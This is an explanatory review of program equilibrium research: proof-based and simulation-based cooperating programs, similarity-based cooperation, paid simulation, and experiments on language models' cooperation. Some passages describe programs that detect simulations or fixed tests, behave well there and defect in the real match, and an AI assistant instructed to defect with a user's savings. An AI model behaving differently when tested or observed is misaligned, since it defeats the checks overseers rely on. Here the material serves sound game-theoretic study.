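An error in an exercise marked "easy" suggests that working out these matches by hand is unreliable. Duclaux and colleagues instead used Lean 4 to prove the outcome of each match. Lean's kernel, a small checking program, verifies every step of the proofs. They did not run the programs, because the proof searches would take far too long.

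Duclaux and colleagues' main table covers the 78 pairings of 12 programs, including each program against its own copy. They settled 69 of these. The other nine all involve DUPOC or CIMCIC and depend on the bounded consistency problem. For these nine, the Lean theorems state what each program does if the required proof fits within the limit and what it does if the proof doesn't fit. In later calculations, Duclaux and colleagues assume that it doesn't fit unless they say otherwise, and they repeat the calculations under the opposite assumption.

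AI agents based on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the Lean code in about two months. The human researchers designed the definitions, theorem statements and overall structure. The work contains about 11,000 theorems and lemmas and adds no axioms to Lean's standard three. Lean's kernel checks every proof, so it doesn't matter whether a person or a language model wrote it.

Lean's kernel can't check whether a definition means what its designers intended. If the definition of proof length were wrong, the theorems would be correct but about something else. Duclaux and colleagues therefore isolated ten definitions on which every result depends, such as those for proof length, bounded provability and what a program plays. A sceptical reader need only check these ten and the theorem statements, because the kernel checks the rest.

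*Proving Your Way to Cooperation*, a paper from a 2026 workshop at the machine learning conference ICML, took a similar approach with nine programs. It presents Lean proofs written by hand for the 45 pairings, and a system of AI agents, built later, that turns a plain-language description of a strategy into a theorem about its outcomes with a Lean-checked proof. On its own, the system proved 40 of the 45 results again.

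## Cooperate by simulating the opponent: ε-grounded programs

A program that needs a proof before it cooperates can cooperate only with opponents whose code it can reason about. FairBot can analyze a few readable lines of code, but Cooper and colleagues point out that proving anything about the output of a large neural network may be difficult or impossible. FairBot would then find no proof and defect, even if the network was going to cooperate.

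Filan (2026) discussed this with the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld, one of Cooper's co-authors, in *49*, an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP. Oesterheld said he really liked the proof-based work but wondered what programs one can prove things about in practice. Filan suggested that the proofs stand for good beliefs about the other player, and that one hopes something like Löb's theorem holds for those beliefs too. Oesterheld agreed, but said this leaves some gap between the mathematical model and how things would actually work.

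The main argument for simulation is that anyone can run a neural network without understanding it. If Row had to submit a program before Column, plain simulation would be enough. Row would submit a program that runs Column's program and copies its move, and Column would do best to submit one that cooperates. But if both submit such programs at once, each simulates the other in an endless regress, which Howard's step limit could stop only by making both defect.

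In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) proposed that programs simulating each other end the regress at random by cooperating. He was then at Duke University and the Foundational Research Institute, now called the Center on Long-Term Risk, and later moved to Carnegie Mellon University. *Theory and Decision* published the article online in November 2018 and in print in 2019. *Robust program equilibrium* cites Howard, Tennenholtz, van der Hoek and colleagues, and Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem. People preparing for a programming tournament had discussed a version of Oesterheld's idea, called MimicBot, on LessWrong in 2013.

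### A small chance of cooperating outright

Oesterheld's program for the Prisoner's Dilemma is the ε-grounded FairBot. The Greek letter ε (epsilon) stands for a small probability, such as 0.1.

```
given the opponent's code:
    with probability ε:
        cooperate
    otherwise:
        run the opponent's program against this program
        make the move it returns
```

Against CooperateBot, this program always cooperates, as FairBot does. Against DefectBot, it cooperates with probability ε and otherwise defects. It never compares texts, so it treats a reworded opponent the same as the original as long as the two behave alike. Modal agents do too, but only when PA can prove that the two versions behave alike.

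The program is also easy to write. A forum post, *A failed solution to open-source game theory*, implements it in a few lines of Python. Its author chose simulation because proving how an arbitrary program behaves was "certainly out of my skill set". The program has to pass its own source code to the opponent, and it can get that code by quining if the rules do not supply it. It also needs random numbers, which Oesterheld's 2022 note provides by giving each program an endless string of random bits. If the program cooperates outright whenever the first three bits are all 0, for example, ε is 1/8.

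A program could count simulations instead of using randomness, but an opponent could exploit the count. Version 0 would always cooperate, version 1 would run the opponent against version 0 and copy the opponent's move, version 2 would run the opponent against version 1, and so on. An opponent that cooperates with version 9 and defects against version 10 would get 3 against version 10, because version 10 copies the opponent's move against version 9. A repeated game has the same weakness when the players know which round is last. The ε-grounded FairBot has no counter for an opponent to read, since every simulation runs the opponent against the same program.

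### Halting and running time

When two copies meet, Row's program cooperates at once with probability ε. Otherwise it runs Column's program, which either cooperates at once or runs Row's program again. The chance that this chain is still going after n calls is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. The programs therefore halt with probability 1, although an endless chain of calls is conceivable.

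Let m be the average number of program calls in a chain, including the first. The first call always happens, and with probability 1 − ε it starts another chain of the same kind. So m = 1 + (1 − ε)m, which gives m = 1/ε. If ε is 0.1, a chain takes 10 calls on average. About 99% of chains finish within 44 calls, and fewer than one in a billion take more than 200. Column's program runs a separate chain to find its own move, so the whole match takes 2/ε calls on average.

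Both programs always cooperate. The last call in a chain cooperates without simulating anything, the call before it copies that move, and so on back to the start. The value of ε affects how long this takes but not the outcome. If the program defected in the ε case instead, two copies would always defect, as Howard's programs did.

The players can use different values of ε, and one of them can use zero, because a chain ends as long as one of the two programs sometimes stops it. For example, an ε-grounded FairBot with ε = 0.1 cooperates with a plain simulator that always runs its opponent, though a chain that starts with the ε-grounded program takes 19 calls on average instead of 10.

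Filan called the repeated simulations "a little bit wasteful", since a smaller ε means more calls with the same result. Oesterheld replied that a compiler (software that turns source code into something a machine can run) could shorten the process. If it recognised that both programs were ε-grounded, it could draw the length of the chain at random without making the calls. For two ε-grounded FairBots, it could just return "cooperate". This shortcut would save little against a neural network that does not simulate anyone, but in that case the program runs at most one simulation.

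### When cooperation is the best reply

Suppose Row submits the ε-grounded FairBot, and Column submits a program that cooperates with it with probability q. Row's program cooperates unconditionally with probability ε. Otherwise it simulates Column's program and copies the resulting move, which is cooperation with probability q, so it cooperates with total probability ε + (1 − ε)q.

With the standard payoffs, Column gets 1, plus 2 if Row cooperates, minus 1 if Column cooperates. Column's average payoff is therefore

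1 + 2[ε + (1 − ε)q] − q = 1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)q.

If ε is below one half, this payoff rises with q, so Column does best by always cooperating and gets 2. If ε is exactly one half, Column gets 2 whatever program it submits. If ε is above one half, Column does best by always defecting, because Row's program cooperates unconditionally too often for its copying to deter defection.

| ε | Average calls per chain | Column always defects | Column cooperates half the time | Column always cooperates |
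|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 1.02 | 1.51 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.6 | 1.67 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 2 |

Two ε-grounded FairBots always cooperate with each other. When ε is at most one half, each is a best reply to the other, so the pair is a program equilibrium. Setting ε = 0.1 keeps the chains of simulations short and still gives a constant defector only 1.2.

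For other versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, let T be the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for cooperating against a defector. A constant defector gets εT + (1 − ε)P on average. This is no more than R if

ε ≤ (R − P)/(T − P).

With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the limit on ε is 1/2. Oesterheld's 2022 note uses payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, which raise the limit to 2/3. For that game, the note restates the 2018 result that two ε-grounded FairBots form a Nash equilibrium and cooperate if neither ε exceeds 2/3 and at least one is above zero.

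That condition is sufficient when T + S is no greater than R + P, as in both of these games. When T is larger, Column may do better by defecting occasionally than by defecting always. Suppose Column's program defects with a small probability d. It gains about (T − R)d, because it sometimes gets T in place of R. It loses about (1 − ε)(R − S)d, because Row's program copies some of its defections. Deterring such a program requires

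ε ≤ (2R − T − S)/(R − S).

For example, if T rises from 3 to 3.5 and the other payoffs stay the same, the limit on ε is 0.4 for a constant defector and 0.25 for an occasional one. With ε = 0.3, a constant defector gets 1.75, while a program that defects one time in ten gets slightly more than 2. If T is 4 or more, no positive ε makes full cooperation a best reply.

*Prediction Based Robust Cooperation*, a forum post about MIRI's move from proofs to probabilistic prediction, describes a similar program that fails because it lacks this balance. The program, NicerBot, estimates the probability that its opponent will cooperate, then cooperates with that probability plus ε. According to the post, NicerBot is not a best reply to itself. If ε is 0.1, NicerBot always cooperates with an opponent that cooperates only 90% of the time, so the opponent averages 2.1. The same opponent averages 1.92 against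 the ε-grounded FairBot, because that program cooperates every time only if its opponent does.

### Turning repeated-game strategies into programs

Oesterheld compared his ε-grounded FairBot to tit for tat, a strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. FairBot does the same within a single match, with simulations in place of earlier rounds.

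He then generalised the method to other two-player games. An ε-grounded πBot has an opening move and a rule, π, that gives a reply to each move the opponent might make:

```
given the opponent's code:
    with probability ε:
        play the opening move
    otherwise:
        run the opponent's program against this program
        play the reply that π gives to the move it returns
```

When two such programs meet, the innermost call in the chain corresponds to the first round of a repeated game. Each call outwards corresponds to the next round, and the outermost call produces the move that the program actually makes. A chain has exactly n calls with probability ε(1 − ε)ⁿ⁻¹, which is also the probability that a repeated game lasts exactly n rounds if it has a chance ε of ending after each round. A small ε therefore corresponds to a game that the players expect to be long, which is when tit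 for tat works best.

The payoffs also match. In a repeated game, a constant defector gets 3 from tit for tat in the first round and 1 in every later round. If ε is 0.1, the program is on its "first round" with probability 0.1 and on a later one with probability 0.9, so the defector averages 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.2, as in the table. The two limits on ε are also the standard conditions for tit for tat to be in equilibrium with itself when a repeated game continues with probability 1 − ε.

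A designer could also choose a more forgiving rule, such as answering a defection by cooperating one time in five, in case the defection was an accident. In the repeated game, a constant defector would average 1.4 in each round after the first. Against the corresponding program with ε = 0.1, it averages 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1.4 = 1.56, which is still less than 2, so this program also deters defection. For games with many degrees of cooperation, Oesterheld suggested a rule that is always slightly more cooperative than the opponent, so that a long chain of simulations might move towards a good outcome.

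Oesterheld proved that these programs inherit properties of the strategies behind them, including how far an opponent can exploit them. Any program that plays against a πBot receives the same input every time it runs, so its chance of making each move is always the same. It therefore gets exactly what a player in the repeated game would get by choosing moves with those chances in every round. So if no player in the repeated game can get more than a certain payoff against the strategy, no program can get more than that against the πBot.

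Suppose two strategies of this kind are in equilibrium in the repeated game and lead to the same pair of moves in every round, as two tit-for-tat players do. Then the corresponding πBots also make those moves and are also in equilibrium, since neither player can gain by submitting a different program.

### One simulation at a time

The rule π takes only the opponent's last move as input, so it can't express some familiar strategies. Grim trigger cooperates until the opponent defects and then defects forever, so it depends on the whole history. Win-stay, lose-switch repeats its own last move if the opponent cooperated and changes it if the opponent defected, so it depends on its own last move as well as the opponent's.

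It could find out by simulating both programs, but each call would then start two more with probability 1 − ε, or 1.8 on average if ε is 0.1. Ten levels down, there would be about 357 calls on average. The process is sure to end only if ε is at least one half, which means the program ignores its opponent at least half the time. Programs that simulate two opponents in a three-player game have the same problem. Cooper and colleagues later solved it by controlling the random numbers that the simulated programs receive. *Commitment games with conditional information disclosure* extended Oesterheld's programs to more players and to private information.

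Even with two players, πBots cannot reach every outcome in Tennenholtz's folk theorem. One example is the unequal agreement in which Row always cooperates and Column cooperates three times in four. Tennenholtz's programs can enforce it because they check Column's code. A πBot playing for Row gets only one simulated move, which may be a defection that the agreement allows. To keep the agreement, it must therefore cooperate whatever that move is. Column can then defect every time and get 3.

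### What simulation requires

Barasz and colleagues gave their programs each other's source code, and Oesterheld kept this assumption. The code must be complete and runnable, and it must be the code that actually chooses the opponent's move, but it does not have to be readable. An ε-grounded program does not search for proofs, so it does not rely on PA being sound. It also works in games with more than two moves. However, it is not deterministic, and it is not strictly unexploitable because it sometimes cooperates with a defector. It also cooperates with the proof-based FairBot.

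The equilibrium argument also requires that an opponent cannot tell whether it is playing the real match or running inside a simulation, a condition that proof-based programs don't need. If it could tell, it would cooperate in the simulation and defect in the real match, and get 3 every time. In the mathematical model, the program cannot distinguish the two situations because it receives the same kind of input in both. On a real computer, a program might inspect the machine's memory and see what started it, so whoever runs the match has to prevent this.

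An opponent that never halts may also prevent a program that simulates it from halting. Cooper and colleagues leave the payoffs undefined when programs don't halt. If the rules count a failure to halt as defection, an opponent that never halts does no better than DefectBot.

The word "robust" in the title of Oesterheld's paper is not a precise term either. He told Filan that it describes an intuition many people find compelling, rather than a formal solution concept like Nash equilibrium. When he and his co-authors presented their later work at a conference, a game theorist found it strange that nobody had formalised it. Slepnev had run into the same difficulty in 2012. The intuition is clear enough when an opponent's code is only worded differently, but less clear when the opponent behaves slightly differently, for example by cooperating 95% of the time. The ε-grounded FairBot cooperates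 with that opponent slightly more than 95% of the time, but Oesterheld thought it unclear how severely a program should punish the other 5%.

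## Cooperation when programs see only part of each other

Programs that search for proofs or simulate their opponent need the opponent's complete code. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2022) gives three reasons to look for a less demanding approach. First, real agents rarely have full access to each other. Second, when they do, the folk theorems allow so many equilibria that players may fail to settle on the same one. Third, full access suits neural networks poorly, because a network that reads another of the same size needs an input at least as large as itself, and most successful networks are far larger than their inputs.

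Their alternative gives each program a single number that measures how much the two programs differ.

### Cooperating with similar programs

In this game, each player submits a policy, which is a rule that turns a number into a move or a random mix of moves. A difference measure compares the two policies and gives each a number, usually with some random noise. A trusted mediator might supply this number, or agents might estimate it roughly by noticing that they came from the same code base.

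In older models of cooperation, agents carry tags, such as a colour, and may cooperate with others that have the same tag. A defector can carry any tag, so in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma with tags, both players defect in every equilibrium. But in the difference game, the number depends on the policies themselves, so a player can't switch to a defecting policy without affecting the number that the opponent's policy receives.

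The simplest policies cooperate if the number is at or below a threshold and otherwise defect. Suppose each player chooses only a threshold, and the measure is the gap between the two thresholds plus noise drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, separately for each policy. If Row chooses 1/2 and Column chooses 3/4, the gap is 1/4. Row's policy cooperates if 1/4 plus its noise is at most 1/2, which has probability 1/4. Column's policy cooperates if 1/4 plus its noise is at most 3/4, which has probability 1/2. With the standard payoffs, Row averages 1.75 and Column averages 1.

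If both players choose a threshold of 1, the gap is 0 and the noise never exceeds 1, so both policies always cooperate. The table shows what happens if Row lowers its threshold while Column's stays at 1. The last column uses the payoffs from Oesterheld and colleagues' example, where mutual cooperation yields 3 and defecting against a cooperator yields 4.

| Row's threshold | Row cooperates | Column cooperates | Row's payoff (standard) | Row's payoff (their example) |
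|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 2 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 80% | 90% | 2 | 2.9 |
| 0.7 | 40% | 70% | 2 | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 0% | 50% | 2 | 2.5 |
| 0.3 | 0% | 30% | 1.6 | 1.9 |

If Row lowers its threshold by 0.1, its cooperation at first falls by 20 percentage points, 10 because the threshold is lower and 10 because the gap is wider. Column's cooperation falls by only 10 points. With the standard payoffs, Row gains as much from its own extra defection as it loses from Column's, until Row no longer cooperates at all. Setting both thresholds to 1 is therefore an equilibrium, but a fragile one, because Row can drop to 1/2 without losing anything and reduce Column's payoff from 2 to 0.5. In the original example, Row loses as soon as it lowers its threshold, so it has a reason to stay at 1.

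The noise lets policies tolerate small differences. Without it, a player facing any threshold above 0 could choose a threshold less than half as high. The gap between the two policies would then be within the opponent's threshold but above the player's own, so the opponent would cooperate and the player would defect. So without noise, only thresholds of exactly 0 could support cooperation, and a policy with that threshold cooperates only with exact copies, much like CliqueBot. With noise, every small step towards defection makes the opponent less likely to cooperate.

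Full cooperation is one of many equilibria. With evenly distributed noise, any common threshold from 0 to 1 is an equilibrium, and so is constant defection. The scale of the noise makes no difference, since multiplying the noise by ten only multiplies the thresholds by ten, but the shape of its distribution matters. If the noise is normally distributed, then with the standard payoffs the thresholds in an equilibrium must be equal and no higher than the most likely noise value. Above that value, a player who lowers their threshold slightly reduces their own cooperation by more than twice as much as they reduce their opponent's, so they gain from the change. In the equilibria that remain, each policy cooperates at most half the time, and each player gets at most 1.5.

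Oesterheld and colleagues also considered players who try to fake similarity. Suppose each player can make the opponent's policy receive a difference of 0 with probability m, and the measure otherwise works as usual. With the standard payoffs, a constant defector then gets 1 + 2m against a policy with threshold 1, so full cooperation stops being an equilibrium when faking succeeds more than half the time.

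### What the measure has to be like

Oesterheld and colleagues proved a folk theorem for these games. Any outcome that gives each player at least their threat value is an equilibrium under some difference measure, even if measures can only take the values 0 and 1. The proof follows Tennenholtz's but replaces text comparison with the difference measure. It uses two policies that produce the desired outcome when the measure is 0 and punish the opponent when it is 1, and the measure is 0 only for this pair.

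This construction can support unequal outcomes. For example, Row can always cooperate while Column cooperates two-thirds of the time, which gives Row a payoff of 1.33 and Column 2.33. But this requires a strange measure that treats Row's policy as identical to Column's, even though the two behave differently, and as different from a copy of itself.

A second theorem rules out such results by requiring the game and the measure to meet these conditions:

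- The game is symmetric, and each move adds a fixed amount to each player's payoff whatever the other player does. In the standard Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating adds 2 to the opponent's payoff and defecting adds 1 to one's own.
- The measure is symmetric. It makes no difference which policy comes first or which player observes the number.
- No policy looks more similar to a given policy than that policy's own copy does.
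- A large difference is uninformative. Whatever move a player wants to make, some policy makes it while looking as different as possible from the opponent's.

Under these conditions, an equilibrium gives both players the same payoff if no other equilibrium is better for one player without being worse for the other. The main idea of the proof is that a player who gets less than the opponent can submit a copy of the opponent's policy. The two policies then look at least as similar as before, and the player who was behind catches up.

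The theorem can fail when its conditions are not met. Suppose that Column's policy, but not Row's, mistakes an exact copy for a different policy one time in ten. If both policies cooperate only with apparent copies, these mistakes make Column defect, so Column averages 2.1 and Row averages 1.8. This is still an equilibrium, and the player with the worse information does better. The theorem also fails if players who cooperate must decide between themselves who gets 3 and who gets 1. Similarity can still support cooperation in that case, but there are two efficient equilibria, each favouring a different player.

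For the Prisoner's Dilemma, the theorem partly resolves the complaint about full access to code. It excludes unequal bargains from the best equilibria, but constant defection and partial cooperation remain possible equilibria, so players still need a way to reach a good one.

### Training networks to use the number

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether neural networks could learn to cooperate in this way. They designed a harder Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperating takes skill. Each network receives ten numbers, along with the measured difference, and outputs three numbers. One fixed formula gives the outputs that count as full cooperation, another gives those that count as full defection, and the payoffs depend on how close the networks' outputs are to each. Both networks get −1 if they fully cooperate and −5 if they fully defect. If one fully defects while the other fully cooperates,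 the defector gets 0 and the cooperator gets −6.

The measure was the average distance between the two networks' outputs on 50 test inputs, plus noise between 0 and 0.1. The networks were small, with three hidden layers and about 9,000 parameters.

Training had two stages. In the first, each network trained separately to do well against a copy of itself and against randomly generated networks. Oesterheld and colleagues called this "Cooperate against Copies and Defect against Random". A network does best by cooperating with its copy, which makes the same choice, and defecting against random networks, which do not reward cooperation. This stage took 100 steps, with 100 random opponents at each step and no noise in the measure.

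In the second stage, the two networks were trained against each other. They took turns for 1,000 rounds. Each turn tested 1,000 small adjustments to one network and kept only those that did not lower its payoff against the other's current version. This tests whether cooperation survives when each network is trained only on its own payoff. The control runs skipped the first stage.

| | Without pretraining | With pretraining |
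|---|---|---|
| Runs | 26 | 28 |
| Runs ending in partial cooperation | 0 | 26 |
| Average payoff per player | −5.26 | −2.77 |
| Standard deviation | 0.20 | 1.19 |

Without pretraining, at least one player ended below −5 in every run. Cooperation is hard to start because a network gains nothing by cooperating with an opponent whose network does not yet reward similarity, and a random adjustment is unlikely to produce both the cooperative formula and the right response to the measured difference.

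In all 28 runs, pretraining worked as intended: the networks cooperated when the difference was small and moved towards defection as it grew. Some of this cooperation survived the second stage in 26 runs. The average payoff was −2.77, a little over halfway from the payoff for mutual defection to the payoff for mutual cooperation. The players' final payoffs differed by only 0.04 on average, which fits the theorem about equal payoffs.

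Oesterheld and colleagues checked whether the networks had reached something like an equilibrium by making 10,000 small random changes to each final network. In all but one of the successful runs, no change improved a network's payoff against its opponent; in the remaining run, three did. The check covered only small changes, so a very different network might still have done better.

The networks cooperated almost fully after pretraining, but much of that cooperation quickly disappeared in the second stage. Oesterheld and colleagues suspected that the pretraining can leave networks too willing to cooperate with dissimilar opponents. A network trained to tell its own copy from random networks has had no practice with an opponent that trained to exploit it. The same pretraining could also fail in many other games, where the best reply to a random opponent is a poor reply to a competent one.

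They also tried Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), in which each network accounts for how its own changes will affect the other's learning. They ran 128 combinations of settings with five random starts each. With the best of the settings they tested further, both players ended better off than under mutual defection in 12 of 20 runs, but only five of these runs had stayed that way for the last 5,000 steps. LOLA can therefore find this kind of cooperation without pretraining, but much less reliably.

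### Language models and similarity scores

In these experiments, the difference measure was part of the game, and Oesterheld and colleagues left open how to construct one for real agents. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, took up this question with large language models. They told each of nine models how similar it was to the other player, as a score from 0% to 100%, and asked it to choose a move in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. They collected ten answers from each model at each score.

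Six models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. Of the other three, GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80%, in seven of ten answers, and never at higher scores. GPT-4o mixed the two moves at every score and became more cooperative only slowly as the score rose.

In the earlier game, a player who submits a more hostile policy changes the number that the opponent receives, so the player has an ordinary reason not to do it. In this experiment, a language model that has already received a score cannot change it by defecting. It can only treat its own choice as evidence of what a similar model will choose, as in Rapoport's argument for cooperation. This reasoning is valid under evidential decision theory but not under causal decision theory, because one model's choice has no effect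 on the other's. GPT 5.4 mini tended to reason causally and defected even when the score was 100%.

Kundu and colleagues turned the evidential reasoning into an equilibrium concept. When both players follow the same strategy and Row considers changing it, Row assumes that Column will make the same change with probability b and otherwise keep the current strategy. The concept reduces to Nash equilibrium when b is 0, and when b is 1 the players choose as if they were exact copies.

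With the standard payoffs, a player who switches from mutual cooperation to defection expects b × 1 + (1 − b) × 3, or 3 − 2b, which is no better than 2 if b is at least 1/2. A player who switches from mutual defection to cooperation expects 2b, which is better than 1 if b is above 1/2. Cooperation therefore replaces defection as the equilibrium when b rises above 1/2. Kundu and colleagues proved that, in any symmetric two-player game, the gap between the payoff at such an equilibrium and the best payoff from identical choices is at most 1 − b times the range of possible payoffs.

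Kundu and colleagues computed similarity scores from models' answers on benchmarks about subjects such as moral dilemmas, science and personality, and the choice of benchmark had little or no effect on cooperation. Three models often cooperated when told only that a score existed but was unavailable, and the Gemini and Claude models responded even to scores that represented random noise. When models judged their similarity by reading each other's reasoning, they consistently rated themselves as highly similar, and cooperated more consistently as a result.

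These results are encouraging if the aim is only to get models to cooperate, but less so for a player who wants protection from exploitation. In the theory, similarity supports cooperation only because a defector looks different from a cooperator, so a similarity score unrelated to the opponent's behaviour doesn't protect the player.

### Paying to simulate the other player

A player can also learn only its opponent's upcoming move. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player can give up some of its payoff to get this information by simulating the other. Only one player can simulate, so there is no endless regress and no need for the random stopping used in ε-grounded programs.

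In their main example, Alice is deciding whether to trust an AI assistant from a company named Bobble with her $100,000 in savings. If the assistant cooperates, it earns a profit of $50,000, which she and Bobble split. If Bobble has instructed it to defect, the assistant takes the whole $150,000. Alice can also walk away, and without simulation she does so in every equilibrium, because Bobble would defect if she trusted it.

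Now suppose Bobble reveals enough code for Alice to simulate the assistant at a cost of $7,000. If she simulates it, she trusts it only if it will cooperate. The payoffs, in thousands of dollars, are as follows, with Alice's first.

| | Bobble cooperates | Bobble defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| Alice walks away | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Alice simulates | 18, 25 | −7, 0 |

Alice won't always simulate. If Bobble always cooperated, she could save the $7,000 by trusting it blindly, and Bobble would then want to defect. In the cooperative equilibrium, Alice is indifferent between trusting and simulating, and Bobble is indifferent between cooperating and defecting. Let d be the probability that Bobble defects. In thousands of dollars, Alice expects 25 − 125d from trusting blindly and 18 − 25d from simulating, and these are equal when d is 7%. Bobble gets 25 by cooperating.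 By defecting it gets 150 if Alice trusts blindly and nothing if she simulates, so it is indifferent when she trusts blindly one time in six and simulates the other five. Alice gains $16,250 on average and Bobble gains $25,000, compared with nothing if she walks away. The equilibrium in which she walks away still exists.

When the cost of simulating falls to $1,000, Alice still simulates five times in six, because that rate keeps Bobble indifferent between cooperating and defecting. Bobble's defection rate falls from 7% to 1%, and Alice's average gain rises to $23,750. In equilibrium, if a player simulates sometimes but not always, the information from a simulation is worth exactly what the simulation costs.

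Kovařík and colleagues proved that simulation helps in a class of games like this one. In these games, both players would do better than in any equilibrium of the original game if the player who might be simulated could publicly commit to a move. Except in games with certain payoff ties, allowing simulation then creates an equilibrium that both players prefer to every original one, as long as simulating reduces the simulator's payoff by a small enough amount.

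The Prisoner's Dilemma is not in this class. Kovařík and colleagues assume that a player who learns the other's move makes the best reply to it. The best reply to a cooperator is to defect, so the option to simulate changes nothing in this game. An ε-grounded program works because its player commits in advance to copying the simulated move, even though defecting would give a higher payoff once the move is known.

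In other games, the option to simulate can do harm. If two players each pick a number and one wins by matching the other's number, simulation helps that player at the other's expense. The option can even hurt the player who has it, as in the following game, where Row may simulate Column. Row's payoff is listed first.

| | Column plays left | Column plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
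| Row plays down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, the equilibrium is for Row to play down and Column to play left, which gives Row 2. If Row simulates Column for free, Column knows that Row will answer left with down and right with up. Column prefers the outcome of up and right, so it plays right, and Row gets 1, which is less than it would get if it couldn't simulate.

Simulation can also leave both players worse off. Suppose two people could start a profitable business, but one of them would then have to protect their share with a four-letter password. If the other could simulate their choice of password, they would steal the money, so the partnership never begins. Kovařík and colleagues also showed that it is computationally hard, in general, to tell whether simulation gives an equilibrium that is at least as good for both players as every equilibrium of the original game.

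The model assumes that a simulation perfectly predicts the opponent, including its random choices. It also assumes that the simulated agent is the one that will play, but Bobble might hand over false code or change the code afterwards.

### Simulations inside simulations

In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) imagined a device that holds two agents' source code, simulates their match and shows both agents the result before they play. The agents never have to read any code themselves.

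One simulation is not enough to sustain cooperation. Agents that have watched it know they are in the real match and can no longer affect each other's moves, so both defect. Their simulated versions have no reason to cooperate either, because they expect the real agents to defect whatever the simulation shows.

Kovařík and colleagues therefore let simulated agents use the device too, at every level of simulation. Each time the device is used, there is a fixed probability, such as 1%, that it won't run another simulation, so the chain eventually ends. The innermost agents move first, having seen nothing. The agents one level up see those moves and then make their own, and so on up to the real agents, who see the moves at every level below them before making the only moves that count.

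An agent that has watched five levels of simulation can't tell whether an agent at a sixth level is watching it, which gives it a reason to cooperate. Suppose both agents defect if they have seen a defection at a lower level and cooperate otherwise. Let p be the probability that the device runs another simulation. An agent about to move is then in the real match with probability 1 − p. With the standard payoffs, defecting in the real match earns it 3 instead of 2. If it defects in a simulation, the agents above see this and defect too, so the real payoff is 1 instead of 2. Defecting therefore earns 3(1 − p) + p on average, which is no better than 2 if p is at least 1/2. If the device refuses to run another simulation only 1% of the time, defecting earns an average of 1.02.

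This is the same calculation that a player makes in a repeated game that continues with probability p after each round. Kovařík and colleagues proved that the two games are strategically equivalent, meaning that any pair of strategies yields the same average payoffs in both. As with ε-grounded programs, the innermost simulation corresponds to the first round. Players receive payoffs in every round of the repeated game, but only in the real match here. The averages are still equal because the real match comes after exactly k levels of simulation with probability pᵏ(1 − p), which is also the weight of the corresponding round in the repeated game.

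The folk theorem for repeated games therefore also applies. For p close enough to 1, any feasible payoffs that give each player more than their threat value are possible in equilibrium. This range is wider than two ε-grounded programs can reach, because those programs see only one simulated move, while the device shows both agents the whole series of moves by both sides. The range includes unfair outcomes. For example, whenever the number of simulations is divisible by ten, one agent could insist on defecting while the other cooperates, and punish any refusal.

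A fixed limit on the number of simulations prevents cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If the device never runs more than three levels, an agent that has watched three levels knows it is in the real match and defects. An agent that has watched two then knows that any agent above it will defect anyway, so it defects too, and the same reasoning applies at each level down to the first. An uncertain limit avoids this.

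The equivalence requires simulations that the agents can't tell from reality. Kovařík and colleagues thought this would be easy to arrange in simple cases. Suppose two donors each want to give more to a charity if the other does. Each could send a trusted third party a program that takes a list of earlier donations and returns an amount up to $100,000. The third party would run the nested simulations and pay the final amounts. If the programs had to make the payments through their owners' bank accounts, the third party would have to build convincing copies of the banks' systems, which would be much harder. The method therefore suits agents that have little contact with the outside world while they decide.

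### Programs that have beliefs about their opponents

A similarity score and a simulated move are both partial evidence about an opponent. In 2026, Duclaux and colleagues proposed a more general model in which a program receives a belief, which is a list of possible opponents with a probability for each. A transparency map determines which belief a program receives for each program the opponent might submit. If the map always puts all the probability on the true opponent, the game is the usual program game. If it always gives the same belief, programs learn nothing about each other.

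Duclaux and colleagues adapt an existing program to this setting by applying its usual rule to each opponent on the list and adding up the probabilities of those it would cooperate with. The program cooperates if the total reaches a threshold called caution. Suppose DUPOC receives a belief that its opponent is another DUPOC with probability 50%, CooperateBot with probability 30% and DefectBot with probability 20%. It would cooperate with the first two, which total 80%, so it cooperates if its caution is 0.8 or less and defects otherwise.

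DUPOC can now be exploited in this setting. If the opponent in the example is really DefectBot, a DUPOC with caution 0.8 cooperates and gets the worst payoff. DUPOC's proofs also concern what an opponent would do if it knew exactly which program it faced. The opponent, like DUPOC, has only a belief about that, so it may act differently.

How much does a program have to reveal before cooperation is possible? Duclaux and colleagues gave a condition under which the information is worthless. A player has undetectable deviations if, for any program they might submit, any belief it might receive and any move they might prefer, there is another program that meets two conditions:

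- It gives the opponent exactly the same belief as the original program.
- It makes the preferred move when it receives that belief.

If both players have undetectable deviations, the outcomes of equilibria without randomisation are the same as in the original game, so both players defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma. To see why, suppose that in some equilibrium Row's move is not a best reply to Column's. Row can switch to a program that looks the same to Column's program but makes a best reply. Column's program receives the same belief as before and makes the same move, so Row gains, which means the original pair was not an equilibrium.

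For example, if Column sees only how Row's program behaves on a fixed set of tests, Row can submit a program that behaves well on those tests and defects on every other input. The tests deter this only if the program can't distinguish a test from the real match, which is also what simulation requires. But in the difference game, even a noisy measure of difference can support cooperation, because defecting more often raises the measured difference on average.

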